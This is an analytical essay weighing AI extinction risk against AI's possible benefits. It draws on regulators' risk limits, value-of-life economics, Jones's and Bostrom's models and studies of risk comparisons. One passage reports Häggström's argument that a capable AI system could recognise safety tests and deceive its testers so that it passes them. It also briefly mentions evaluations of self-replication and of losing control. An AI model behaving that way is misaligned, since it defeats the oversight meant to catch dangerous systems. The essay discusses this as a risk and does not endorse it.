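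Rheinberger used people's choices about road safety to estimate how bad they consider accidents of different sizes. He modelled the badness of an accident that kills d people as d^γ, where a γ above 1 means catastrophe aversion, and estimated γ at 0.84. In our two cases, B is 0.1 × 10^γ times as bad as A, so his estimate would make B about 30 percent less bad. If γ were 2, B would be ten times as bad. But his participants considered accidents that killed between one and six people, and it would be rash to apply the result to eight billion deaths.

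Wording can also reverse people's choices. In a problem devised by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. When the choice was between 400 certain deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, 78 percent chose the gamble. When the same options were described by the number of people saved, 72 percent chose the certain one. In a later experiment by James Druckman that mentioned both deaths and lives saved, 43 percent chose the certain option. A and B have the same structure, so people might well answer a survey differently if it used the wording "a tenth of humanity will die" rather than "nine-tenths of humanity will be saved".

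These studies are good evidence against a general rule that people mind deaths more when they happen together, but they are poor evidence about extinction. Only one of the 19 results involved more than 100,000 deaths, and in nearly all of these problems most of the world carries on as before. Some of Rheinberger's participants also said they would hold a planner responsible for repeated small accidents but saw rare large ones as chance events. That reasoning would hardly apply to an extinction that companies had risked after repeated warnings.

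### Regulators' limits on accidents with many deaths

Safety regulators often set separate limits for individual and collective risk. For collective risk, they use an FN curve, which plots how often accidents kill N or more people. Where the curve rises above a limit line, accidents that deadly are too frequent.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives one point on such a line. Its report *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE applies it directly only to major industrial installations, and warns that it may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium.

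HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since-withdrawn advice to inspectors of chemical sites, draws a line with a slope of −1 through the point on a logarithmic graph. An accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare, so the limit for N deaths is 0.01/N per year. The line gives no extra weight to catastrophes, because frequency times deaths is the same everywhere on it.

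The Netherlands has used a stricter guide value for hazardous sites, 0.001/N² per year for accidents that kill N or more people. Its slope is −2, so an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be 100 times as rare to meet it. Dutch authorities could allow a higher risk if they justified it.

| Deaths (N or more) | British line, per year | Dutch line, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
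| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 8 billion | about 10⁻¹² | about 10⁻²³ |

The British line would allow extinction about once in 800 billion years, or nearly 60 times the age of the universe. The Dutch line is 500 times stricter for 50 deaths and 80 billion times stricter for extinction. The gap grows by a factor of 160 million because the Dutch line is steeper. Regulators chose both slopes for accidents at industrial sites rather than for extinction.

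Neither figure is useful for judging AI. By one estimate, an asteroid that might cause civilisation to collapse has a 1 in 700,000 chance of hitting the Earth each year, which is more than a million times the British figure. Nobody could show that a new technology meets these limits either, because the chance of a mistake in the calculation would be far greater than 10⁻¹². HSE also believes that some consequences are too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are. Applying that principle strictly leads back to the paralysis objection.

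HSE's limits on individual risk are more useful here. HSE normally considers a risk imposed on members of the public "in the wider interest of society" unacceptable, whatever the benefits, if it exceeds 1 in 10,000 per year. A 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade is about 1 percent a year, roughly 100 times the limit. The 3 percent that AI experts gave for extinction by 2100 in the 2022 tournament is about four times the limit if we spread it evenly over the years, while the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is about half of it. HSE did not design the limit for AI, but applying it requires no extrapolation to eight billion deaths. The limit applies equally to A and B, so it can show that a risk is unfair to each person but not how much worse extinction might be.

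### The value of a statistical life

Economists weigh the cost of safety measures against the value of a statistical life. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure measures how people trade money against small risks. It is not the price of any particular person's life, and hardly anyone would agree to be killed for that amount.

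A standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies this value by the expected number of deaths, so it treats A and B as equally bad. At $10 million a life, each would cost $8 quadrillion, or about 70 years of world output. In 2004 the American judge Richard Posner tried to account for the horror of extinction by using a higher value, $28 million, which he multiplied by a future population of 12 billion to get $336 quadrillion.

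Jones uses the $10 million figure to estimate how much the United States should spend on reducing extinction risk from AI. In his main example, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, spending could remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He concludes that the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. Several of his assumptions are debatable.

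The $10 million figure comes from small risks, and people cannot pay in proportion to avoid large ones. At the same rate, each American would have to pay $1 million, about 12 times the country's annual output per person, to avoid a 10 percent risk. Jones handles this problem reasonably well. In his model, each further dollar people give up hurts more, so the answer is 15.8 percent instead of the 40 percent that simple multiplication gives.

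The amount people would pay to avoid a risk is also a doubtful measure when somebody else is creating the risk. If a company wants to do something that would endanger a farmer, we should ask how much he would have to be paid to accept the risk. That sum is usually larger, and if the risk is high enough, he might refuse any offer.

Jones also assumes that killing everyone is exactly as bad as killing each person separately. In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Chevalier (2025) doubts that societies act on this assumption, and she tests it against spending on asteroid defence. She estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion over ten years and halved a risk of 2.4 in a million per year. This would save about 4,100 American lives on average, at roughly $0.75 million each. That is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method implies for people who would be ten years older.

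Her estimate is rough. About two-fifths of the danger comes from smaller asteroids that could destroy a US city, but she counts them as if they would kill the whole population. Leaving them out raises the figure to about $1.2 million, which is still low. However, government spending may be a poor guide to what people value, just as Starr's critics argued that accident records were. Chevalier cites a survey in which 60 percent of Americans wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's highest priority, and suggests people may find it hard to judge whether the government is spending enough on such unlikely events.

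Low spending could also have a simpler explanation. Jones models a country as a single person who pays for safety and receives the benefit. During the Covid-19 pandemic, people who stayed at home mostly protected themselves, and governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first. But a country that prevents extinction saves everyone, including people in countries that paid nothing. Chevalier warns that other countries may wait for the United States to pay, or take more risks with AI while it holds back.

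The least certain assumption is that spending would work. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the danger, the share of it that spending can remove, and the cost of removing it. Spending nothing was best in 33 percent of them, and spending at least 1 percent of GDP was best in 65 percent. We can't learn from the simulations which of these cases is ours, since Jones chose the ranges himself.

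All these figures leave out future generations. If Jones counts one future generation as large as today's population, his main estimate rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. Valuing extinction as a sum of separate deaths may therefore understate how much we should spend to prevent it, even if his other assumptions are right.

### How much extinction risk growth could justify

In a 2023 paper, published in a journal in 2024, Jones asks what chance of extinction people should accept in return for what AI might offer. If U₀ is the total welfare of present and future people without AI, U₁ is their welfare if AI succeeds, and δ is the chance of extinction, then AI is worth developing when (1 − δ) × U₁ is greater than U₀. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − U₀/U₁.

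This limit depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with a parameter γ, unrelated to Rheinberger's γ. At γ = 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount of utility however rich they are. At γ = 2 or above, utility has a ceiling. Jones assumes that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. With γ = 2, this makes a year of infinite consumption only a sixth better than a year at today's level.

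| γ | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year | AI brings infinite consumption | 10% growth, and death rates halve | Infinite consumption, and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The table shows the highest chance of extinction that each combination would justify. Someone with a γ of 2 or 3 would accept very little risk to become rich, but much more to live longer. Jones explains that longer lives and the risk of extinction are "in the same units", so longer lives can directly offset the risk. He assumes that AI would double life expectancy, from 100 to 200 years.

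A and B come out equal in Jones's model, even though it counts future people, because he assumes that birth rates never change. If a tenth of the population died, every later generation would also be a tenth smaller, so humanity would lose a tenth of its future under A, as it does on average under B. If the survivors instead had more children until the population recovered, the loss under A would be much smaller than under B.

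In Jones's model, people who care more about the distant future accept less risk if AI brings only wealth, since no amount of wealth makes up for a lost future. But if AI also halves death rates, and γ is 2, giving the future much more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. Lower death rates make the population grow faster, and the model adds up the benefit over all later generations. Jones also gives an example with a fixed number of births, where doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the number of people alive at any time. A utilitarian who does not discount the future would accept a 50 percent chance of extinction in exchange for the longer lifespans.

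These high limits apply only if humanity must choose between AI now and no AI ever. Jones grants that it might be better to wait until the risk is lower. Waiting is bad for people who would die in the meantime, and Bostrom's model centres on their life expectancy. For someone who values the next thousand generations as much as this one, a 50-year delay in longer lives would matter very little, while even a 10 percent chance of extinction would put all those generations at risk.

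## Aeroplane, taxi, Russian roulette and surgery as analogies for AI

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tried to calculate how much people alive today would lose from a delay to AI, and compared building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal".

He was answering people who compare AI to Russian roulette. In 2023 the philosopher Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote that even a safer kind of AI would mean playing Russian roulette with humanity, "with a live round in almost every chamber". Fortune (2026) quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who thinks governments are letting private companies play Russian roulette with every human being and calls this "a total dereliction of duty".

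Häggström gives a similar analogy, in which you are in the back seat of a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The annoyed driver asks whether to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills all four of you. Häggström expects any sane passenger to decline.

| Question | Aeroplane | Taxi | Russian roulette | Surgery | Extinction from AI |
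|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the risk? | The passenger, in the thought experiment | The passengers, if they say yes | Companies, for everyone | The patient | Companies and governments |
| What unit does the number cover? | One flight | One jump | One pull of the trigger | One operation | One model, a decade, or all future AI |
| How often do people run the risk? | Once per ticket | Once | Once, or until the gun fires | Usually once | Extinction once, risky decisions many times |
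| Where does the number come from? | The engineers' judgement | The passenger's quick estimate | The number of bullets | Records of past operations | Judgement |
| Who dies together? | Everyone on board | Four people | Everyone, in the AI versions | One patient | Everyone |
| What happens if one declines? | A missed trip | A five-minute wait | Nothing | Death within months | Deaths from other causes continue |
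| What does success bring? | The trip | Five minutes | Nothing | Years of better health | Disputed |

The last row covers gains, which the six questions about risk leave out because what a passenger gains from a flight is obvious. With AI, people disagree about the gain as much as they do about the danger.

### What the taxi and the revolver leave out

Writing in August 2025, Häggström names three differences between his taxi example and OpenAI's release of GPT-5. In the taxi, the passenger knows the odds, the stakes are far smaller, and the driver asks permission. Häggström thinks all three differences give Sam Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

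He is right about the odds and the permission. According to Häggström, OpenAI concluded in its GPT-4 report that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that the risks needed further research. OpenAI released it anyway, like a driver jumping the gap in the bridge without knowing how wide it was.

The stakes are less clear with AI, because they are larger on both sides. Häggström grants that five minutes is insignificant beside the good GPT-5 might do. For a passenger with 40 years left, a 1 percent chance of death means losing almost five months of life on average, about 42,000 times the five minutes she would save. But if one passenger were having a heart attack, and waiting would raise his risk of dying by ten percentage points, the jump would kill an average of 0.04 people and save about 0.1. The driver should still ask, but a sane family might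 well say yes.

The taxi is therefore a good analogy for a company that takes a serious risk to save a little time, for example by skipping a few weeks of tests on a chatbot. It gives no reason to think that the gains from AI in general are as small as saving five minutes.

Russian roulette offers no gain apart from a thrill or a wager, so even one bullet is too many. Hunt and Yampolskiy argue that with superintelligence almost every chamber is loaded. They say that controlling one would require people to explain and predict its choices and to check those explanations and predictions, and they think nobody can do this for a mind far cleverer than ours. They also write that there is "no hurry" to build one, the point on which Bostrom disagrees with them most.

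Hunt and Yampolskiy called for a pause in 2023, but in September 2026 Yampolskiy told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that a permanent ban is needed, because no complex software can run forever without a single mistake. The analogy with Russian roulette would lead us to expect a permanent ban, since there is no reason to wait for a safer version of a game that offers nothing.

Russell's remedy fits his Russian roulette analogy less well. In the Handelsblatt interview *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he says companies should have to prove that superintelligence is safe and benefits people. Nobody could prove either of Russian roulette, so his analogy seems to be about who is holding the gun. His remedy treats AI more like an aircraft awaiting certification, though he adds that "safe" is fairly easy to define for an aeroplane and hard to define for AI. The engineers in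 the 2023 essay might disagree about whether their aeroplane will crash, but they would agree on what a crash is and what the aeroplane has to do to be safe.

### Bostrom's patient

Bostrom's patient has advanced coronary artery disease. Without bypass surgery he can expect to live several more months, and his risk of dying on any given day is small but rising. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds he will gain many healthier years.

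In the surgery analogy, humanity's disease is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day from illness, old age and other causes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, since we will all die within decades.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, and counts only people who are alive today. Without superintelligence, they have an average of about 40 years left, because life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median person is a little over 30. With it, medicine might give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone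 immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This is Jones's rule with years of life in place of welfare, so the limit is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If success raises the average from 40 years to only 60, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. If those 60 years are also twice as good as life today, Bostrom counts each one double, and the limit rises to 67 percent.

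Even the odds in Hunt and Yampolskiy's revolver analogy meet this test. With five rounds in six chambers, the chance of survival is one in six, and a sixth of 1,400 years is 233 years, far more than 40. Bostrom and his opponents could therefore agree that superintelligence is very likely to kill everyone and still disagree about whether to build it.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI-driven medicine added only two years to the average life, the limit would be 1 − 40/42, or about 5 percent. Hinton's risk estimate of 10 to 20 percent is well above that limit but far below 97 percent. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But a reader who doubts that it would stop ageing can accept his reasoning and still reject a 10 percent risk.

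### Waiting for a safer operation

In Bostrom's second model, humanity can wait for safer AI, as a patient can wait for a better surgeon. Every year before the launch, each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying, while safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk from AI.

Suppose the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it by two percentage points. But each person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year and missing a launch with an 80 percent chance of success, which reduces their chance of benefiting by two points. These effects almost cancel out, and the best wait is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the first year of waiting lowers it by five points, while the loss from dying during the wait is little more than one point. The best wait is then 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19 percent.

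The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r + ρ), where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the yearly death rate after it, r is the speed at which the risk falls, and ρ is the discount rate, or how much less people value a year of life the later it comes. The table gives this risk threshold and the best wait if the risk starts at 50 percent.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Limit, no discounting | Wait from 50% | Limit, 3% discounting | Wait from 50% |
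|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | 44% | Never launch |
| 1% | 69% | None | 37% | 29.1 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 15% | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 3.2% | 3.9 years |

A long wait is best only if the risk starts high and safety research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, it is best to launch despite the terrible risk, because waiting would do little to reduce it. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough.

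Discounting matters most when progress is slow. At 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Discounting therefore makes success less than twice as good as declining, rather than 35 times as good, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 to 44 percent. If life after the launch is also much better than life today, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

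The death rate in the model from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes delay look more harmful than it is. The model assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, which would be about 200 million deaths. The actual figure is about 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.8 percent of the people alive. Bostrom's rate gives the right average remaining lifespan but spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people who have 40 years left are unlikely to die in the next five. At the actual death rate, if the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is roughly ten years instead of eight months. In a note introducing the paper online, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on specific numbers. That is good advice, but it applies equally to his conclusion that delays should usually be modest.

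In a later version of the model, Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive once researchers have a finished system to study. In his main scenarios, the risk falls by 70 percent a year for the first few months, then 25 percent a year for a year, and more slowly after that. The best policy is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

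The value of a pause just before launch depends on what researchers could learn from a finished system. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, a system with a 30 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 30 percent of the time. Häggström argues that tests become useless if a system is clever enough to recognise them and deceive the testers. If he is right, the most dangerous systems might pass every test, and the pause would be much less valuable than Bostrom expects.

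### Who the patient is

The most common objection to the surgery analogy, which Häggström also makes, is that nobody asked the patient. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the paper gives no place to the patient's preferences and lets a utilitarian planner set the date of the operation. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that someone else can still work out the trade-offs to help. He added that the people who decide about AI will probably not have much legitimacy, so it is useful to know what each outcome would mean for everyone else.

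His reply defends the calculation well. A doctor does nothing wrong by telling a patient that an operation would probably lengthen his life, but she still needs his consent to operate.

The surgery analogy also treats everyone as one patient, although different people would benefit from different launch dates. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula implies that an elderly woman who can expect another five years does best if the launch happens today, as she would at any risk below about 65 percent. A young man who can expect another 60 years does best by waiting about 13 years, until the risk is down to 13 percent, and by then she would probably be dead.

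Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and thinks that if we give extra weight to the worst off, as many ethicists recommend, we should launch earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. This is a serious reply, and young, healthy people can easily forget it. But it settles a conflict between patients by deciding whose interests count for more, and a surgeon operating on one patient doesn't have to make that decision.

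The paper leaves out future people, which is surprising because Bostrom's earlier work did much to make them central to the debate about extinction. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not consider this perspective the whole truth, and that it makes sense to study one part of a complicated ethical question at a time. He also thinks governments act more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

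One participant in the discussion tested how much this omission matters. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, launching after eight months gives each person a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If people would give up 10 percent of that for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years, and the risk would fall from about 19 to 6 percent. This suggests that the case for launching soon is fragile. But 10 percent of 1,120 years is 112 years, more than anyone can expect to live today, so people would have to care a good deal about the future to give it up.

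### What the patient would want

A person might also reject the operation because he does not value years of life the way Bostrom's simplest model does. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately, even though it would leave their life expectancy unchanged. In a later model, he assumes that each extra year is worth somewhat less than the one before.

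The assumption makes little difference unless people also discount the future. Someone with the utility function he uses would gamble to double her remaining years only if the chance of success were at least 60 percent. But she would accept a 93 percent risk of death for the chance to live 1,400 years. If she discounted the future at 3 percent, she would accept a 35 percent risk.

She would refuse a 10 percent risk only if she thought 1,400 years were worth less than 1.11 times as much as 40. Most people must feel something like this if Häggström is right that they would refuse even a 1 percent risk for a thousand years. This need not be irrational, since a woman who wants to see her children grow up and finish her life's work may not care much about the fifth century of her life.

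Bostrom considers a similar view, that a life is like a cup which is full at around 70. He suspects this view comes from the loneliness and illness of old age, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to live, but not of how much risk they would take to live for centuries. Häggström warns that it is paternalistic to override people's stated wishes on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests, and he finds this especially hard to defend when the result may be everyone's death.

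A patient could also survive surgery and regret it, but in Bostrom's model a launch either kills everyone or gives everyone a long life. Some participants in the discussion feared that a small group would control superintelligence and keep everyone else in servitude, perhaps for centuries. That possibility counts against launching, and long lives would make it worse. In favour of launching, Bostrom observes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so people who want only to maximise their life expectancy could tolerate an even higher chance of losing control of it.

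In a footnote, Bostrom allows x to be the expected fraction of humanity that dies, instead of the probability that everyone does. The simplest model therefore treats a 97 percent chance of extinction the same as killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second, and people who care about future generations should like the first even less.

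Bostrom has replied that his model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to call a 97 percent risk acceptable on that basis. He adds that deliberately killing people chosen by lottery may be worse than allowing a technology to develop, and that the lottery leaves survivors and victims with very unequal lives. These are fair points, but the paper's abstract concludes that high probabilities of catastrophe are often "worth accepting", and people who read only the abstract will not know how much the calculation leaves out. The popular economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the abstract without comment in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

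### Postponing the operation

Critics also objected that humanity's illness might have other treatments, since better medicine could lengthen lives without superintelligence. Some participants in the discussion wanted Bostrom to estimate how likely that is. He replied that progress against ageing has been slow, but agreed that a breakthrough would justify a longer wait. In one scenario he modelled, where systems ready for launch exist today with a 50 percent risk, the best pause is 1.3 years. It rises to 6.3 years if medicine has already cut the death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds.

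However, postponing AI is much harder than postponing an operation, because nobody has the authority to postpone AI for the whole world. Bostrom warns that a pause could push the work into secret or military projects, or come so early that people are unwilling to pause again when it matters. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, so that AI would advance dangerously fast when it ended. He is least worried by a leading company that uses up its lead on extra precautions, because that pause ends when a rival catches up.

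These warnings are plausible, but each describes a pause that goes wrong, and a badly managed race could go wrong too. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### The cost of declining

The surgery analogy accounts for the harm that declining a risk can do. In the other three, a person who declines loses little or nothing. If superintelligence could cure most diseases, then without it, people would die who might have lived. Those deaths are easy to overlook because people already die of these diseases, mostly in hospitals and at home.

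Counting deaths can also show how much a delay must lower the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. A 10 percent chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, about as many as occur from all causes in 13 years. About 62 million people die each year, so delaying AI by a year would mean failing to save at most about 0.8 percent of humanity. If the delay lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points, it saves lives on average, even if we ignore future generations.

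A year's delay would probably do less harm than the 62 million figure implies, because that figure is right only if superintelligence ends all deaths as soon as it is launched. Bostrom himself notes that new treatments need clinical trials and then time to reach people around the world. Also, if AI adds only a few years to each life, an 85-year-old who dies during the delay loses much less than a child who dies in an extinction.

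The 170,000 daily deaths are a strong reason against delay for its own sake and a good answer to Hunt and Yampolskiy's remark that there is no hurry. But whether to delay depends on how much safer AI would become in the meantime. People who disagree about AI disagree about this too, so Häggström and Bostrom could both accept the figure without either having to change his mind.

### One formula for every analogy

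Applying Bostrom's simplest formula to all the analogies shows the assumptions behind each one. For the table, we assume that a healthy person has 40 years left, that a holiday is worth a week of life to the passenger, and that the heart patient would live six months without the operation and ten years after a successful one. The figures for the holiday and the patient are invented.

| Choice | Years left if one declines | Years left if it succeeds | Highest risk worth taking |
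|---|---|---|---|
| Russian roulette | 40 | 40 | None |
| Jumping the bridge | 40 | 40 and five minutes | 1 in 4 million |
| Flying on holiday | 40 | 40 and a week | 1 in 2,000 |
| Heart surgery | 0.5 | 10 | 95% |
| AI that makes life 10 percent better but no longer | 40 | 40, each worth 1.1 | 9% |
| AI that adds 20 years | 40 | 60 | 33% |
| AI that stops ageing | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |

The 2023 essay's 10 percent is 200 times the limit for the holiday and about a tenth of the limit for the heart patient. The analogies therefore assume how large AI's benefits are without giving evidence for it. Comparing building AI to boarding a dangerous aeroplane assumes that the benefits are about as small as those of a holiday, while comparing it to surgery assumes that they are enormous or that we are in a desperate condition without AI.

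The surgery analogy also depends on who the patient is. If the patient is each person alive today, the condition is fatal, since almost all of us will be dead within a century unless medicine improves enormously. It is much less certain that humanity as a whole has a fatal condition. More than twice as many people are born each day as die, so humanity can outlive all its present members, as it has many times before. It would need the operation only if other dangers, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war, were likely to wipe it out. Bostrom thinks such dangers are growing, but his calculation does not depend on them, because he counts the death of every person now alive as the illness to be cured.

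## What tests of risk comparisons and AI messages have found

Researchers can partly test whether comparing AI to an aeroplane or surgery helps people think, by studying how readers react. Most tests of risk comparisons have been about factories. In the 1980s American chemical companies had to explain their emissions to people living nearby, and managers often compared the danger with that of smoking or driving.

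### The 1988 ranking

In 1988 Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic wrote a manual on risk comparisons for the Chemical Manufacturers Association. They sorted comparisons into five ranks by how much each strains the audience's trust. People who suspect a company of playing down a danger tend to resent a comparison that seems to decide for them whether the danger is acceptable. The last column of the table gives an AI equivalent for each rank.

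| Rank | What the manager compares the risk with | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | The same risk at another time, an official standard, or another estimate of it | AI experts' estimate of extinction risk beside the superforecasters' |
| 2 | The risk of not acting, another way to do the same job, or the same risk elsewhere | Extinction risk with advanced AI and without it |
| 3 | The risk at its peak, or the same harm from all sources | AI's share of the total risk of extinction |
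| 4 | Costs, benefits, risks to workers, or other causes of the same disease | Deaths AI might cause beside deaths it might prevent |
| 5 (worst) | An unrelated risk | Flying, driving or Russian roulette |

The manual's classic example of a bad comparison is a manager who tells a public meeting that the plant's emissions are less dangerous than the drive to the meeting. He seems to claim that people who accept the risk of driving have no right to object to the emissions. But driving is voluntary, familiar and partly under the driver's control, and the emissions are none of these. Comparing the emissions with the traces of a natural poison in peanut butter may be even worse, because hardly anyone thinks of peanut butter as dangerous.

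Covello, Sandman and Slovic based the ranking on experience, and they let managers use a low-ranked comparison, with caution, when nothing else would make the point. They wrote mainly about companies that wanted to reassure people, whereas writers who compare AI to an unsafe aeroplane want to alarm them.

### Testing the ranking

Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990), in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, asked four groups of people to judge the 14 statements that the manual gave as examples of its categories. The groups imagined advising a plant manager who was about to speak to worried but not hostile residents. Their judgements of which statements were acceptable did not correlate with the manual's ranking.

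People even rated the comparisons with unrelated risks fairly well, although critics had long attacked such comparisons and a 1978 editorial in *Nature* had called them "the kindergarten of risk". Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990), in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?*, found this surprising. Two of them had helped write the manual. They granted that the critics might have been wrong, but pointed out that the study had used only one situation, a calm one. They also agreed with Roth and colleagues that the statement about unrelated risks may have done well because it was modest. In it, the manager said he only wanted to put the risk in context, and did not argue that people should accept it.

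Slovic and his co-authors then described their own experiment, in which 117 people acted as jurors in a lawsuit over asbestos in a school. All the jurors learned that three years at the school would add 0.23 in a million to a pupil's lifetime risk of death, less than the risk of a single car trip in the 1970s. Some also saw a table of other risks, including 11 in a million from eating peanut butter every day and 88,000 in a million from 20 years of smoking. An expert witness for the company explained the table and said he would happily send his own family to the school.

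A third group also read a reply by an expert for the school. She argued that accepting one risk does not oblige anyone to accept a smaller one, and that the pupils had not chosen the asbestos and got no benefit from it.

| What the jurors received | Jurors | Average rating of the risk (1 to 7) | Found the company guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate alone | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| The estimate and the comparisons | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
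| The estimate, the comparisons and the reply | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

The comparisons lowered jurors' ratings of the risk only when nobody challenged them. The school's expert conceded in her reply that the risk might be very low, yet jurors who read the reply rated the risk as high as jurors who had seen no comparisons. She also suggested that asbestos levels might sometimes be higher than the average, so some jurors may have doubted the estimate. Others may have used the rating to express disapproval, which would fit survey findings that risk ratings partly reflect how people feel about a hazard.

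The jurors who had received only the estimate then saw the comparisons and answered again. Of these 30 people, 21 lowered their rating of the risk, but only two changed their verdict from guilty to not guilty. Comparisons seem to change people's idea of how large a risk is more easily than their view of whether a company may impose it. Slovic and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment was small and its trial artificial.

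In studies published in 2003 and 2004, Branden Johnson tested whether conflict makes risk comparisons less welcome. For the later study, *Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims* (2004), Johnson asked 303 New Jersey residents to judge ten comparisons made by the manager of an imaginary factory. In some versions the manager and the town were in conflict, and in some he added, "So our factory's risks should be acceptable to you."

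On average, people rated every comparison positively, whether or not there was a conflict. The manager's claim that people should accept the risk did not lower the ratings either, and those who never saw the claim were just as likely to think he was trying to persuade them. As in 2003, people's preferences among the comparisons varied greatly, so a single ranking may never fit an audience well.

But the comparisons did not significantly reduce people's estimates of the risk. People who read about a conflict and saw the manager's claim found the factory's risk less acceptable than people who read about no conflict. A manager could therefore test his message, find that people liked it, and still fail to persuade them that the factory's risk was acceptable.

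These studies measure three outcomes: whether people like a message, whether they understand how large the risk is, and whether they find the risk acceptable. Roth and colleagues measured only people's opinions of the statements. The mock trial measured how large participants thought the risk was and what verdict they reached. Johnson measured all three outcomes, but his results don't show whether people's estimates became more accurate.

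In *Common Misconceptions About Risk Communication* (National Academies Press, 1989), the US National Research Council concluded that comparisons can help people grasp unfamiliar magnitudes but cannot establish that a risk is acceptable. For example, home fires kill about a tenth as many Americans as cars do, but a homeowner who drives should still take care with the gas stove. The council preferred comparisons of the same hazard at different times, or of different ways to achieve the same purpose. When neither is possible, it recommended comparing the risk with several others that have similar qualities, in case readers misjudge one.

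The council's conclusion counts against the aeroplane analogy. People need help to grasp a risk of 0.23 in a million, but most adults have a reasonable idea of what 10 percent means, so the aeroplane adds little to their understanding of the risk's size. It mainly encourages them to judge the risk unacceptable, and the council thought comparisons could not establish whether a risk is acceptable. Harari and colleagues do ask a question and leave the answer to readers, though few readers would hesitate over it.

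In *Is This a Good Risk Comparison?*, Sandman (1993) turns the lessons into a checklist. He asks speakers whether they are sure of the data on both risks, and whether they would find the comparison useful or irritating if the risk worried them. He also asks whether they have included any smaller risks, since someone who wants only to show how large a risk is would give both smaller and larger examples. Writers on AI rarely do this. A fair list for a 10 percent risk would include something safer, such as an ordinary flight, and something more dangerous, such as Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers.

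### Messages about AI

Nobody seems to have tested the aeroplane analogy against a number alone, another analogy or a plain description of the danger. Researchers have tested some parts of it, including its appeal to expert opinion.

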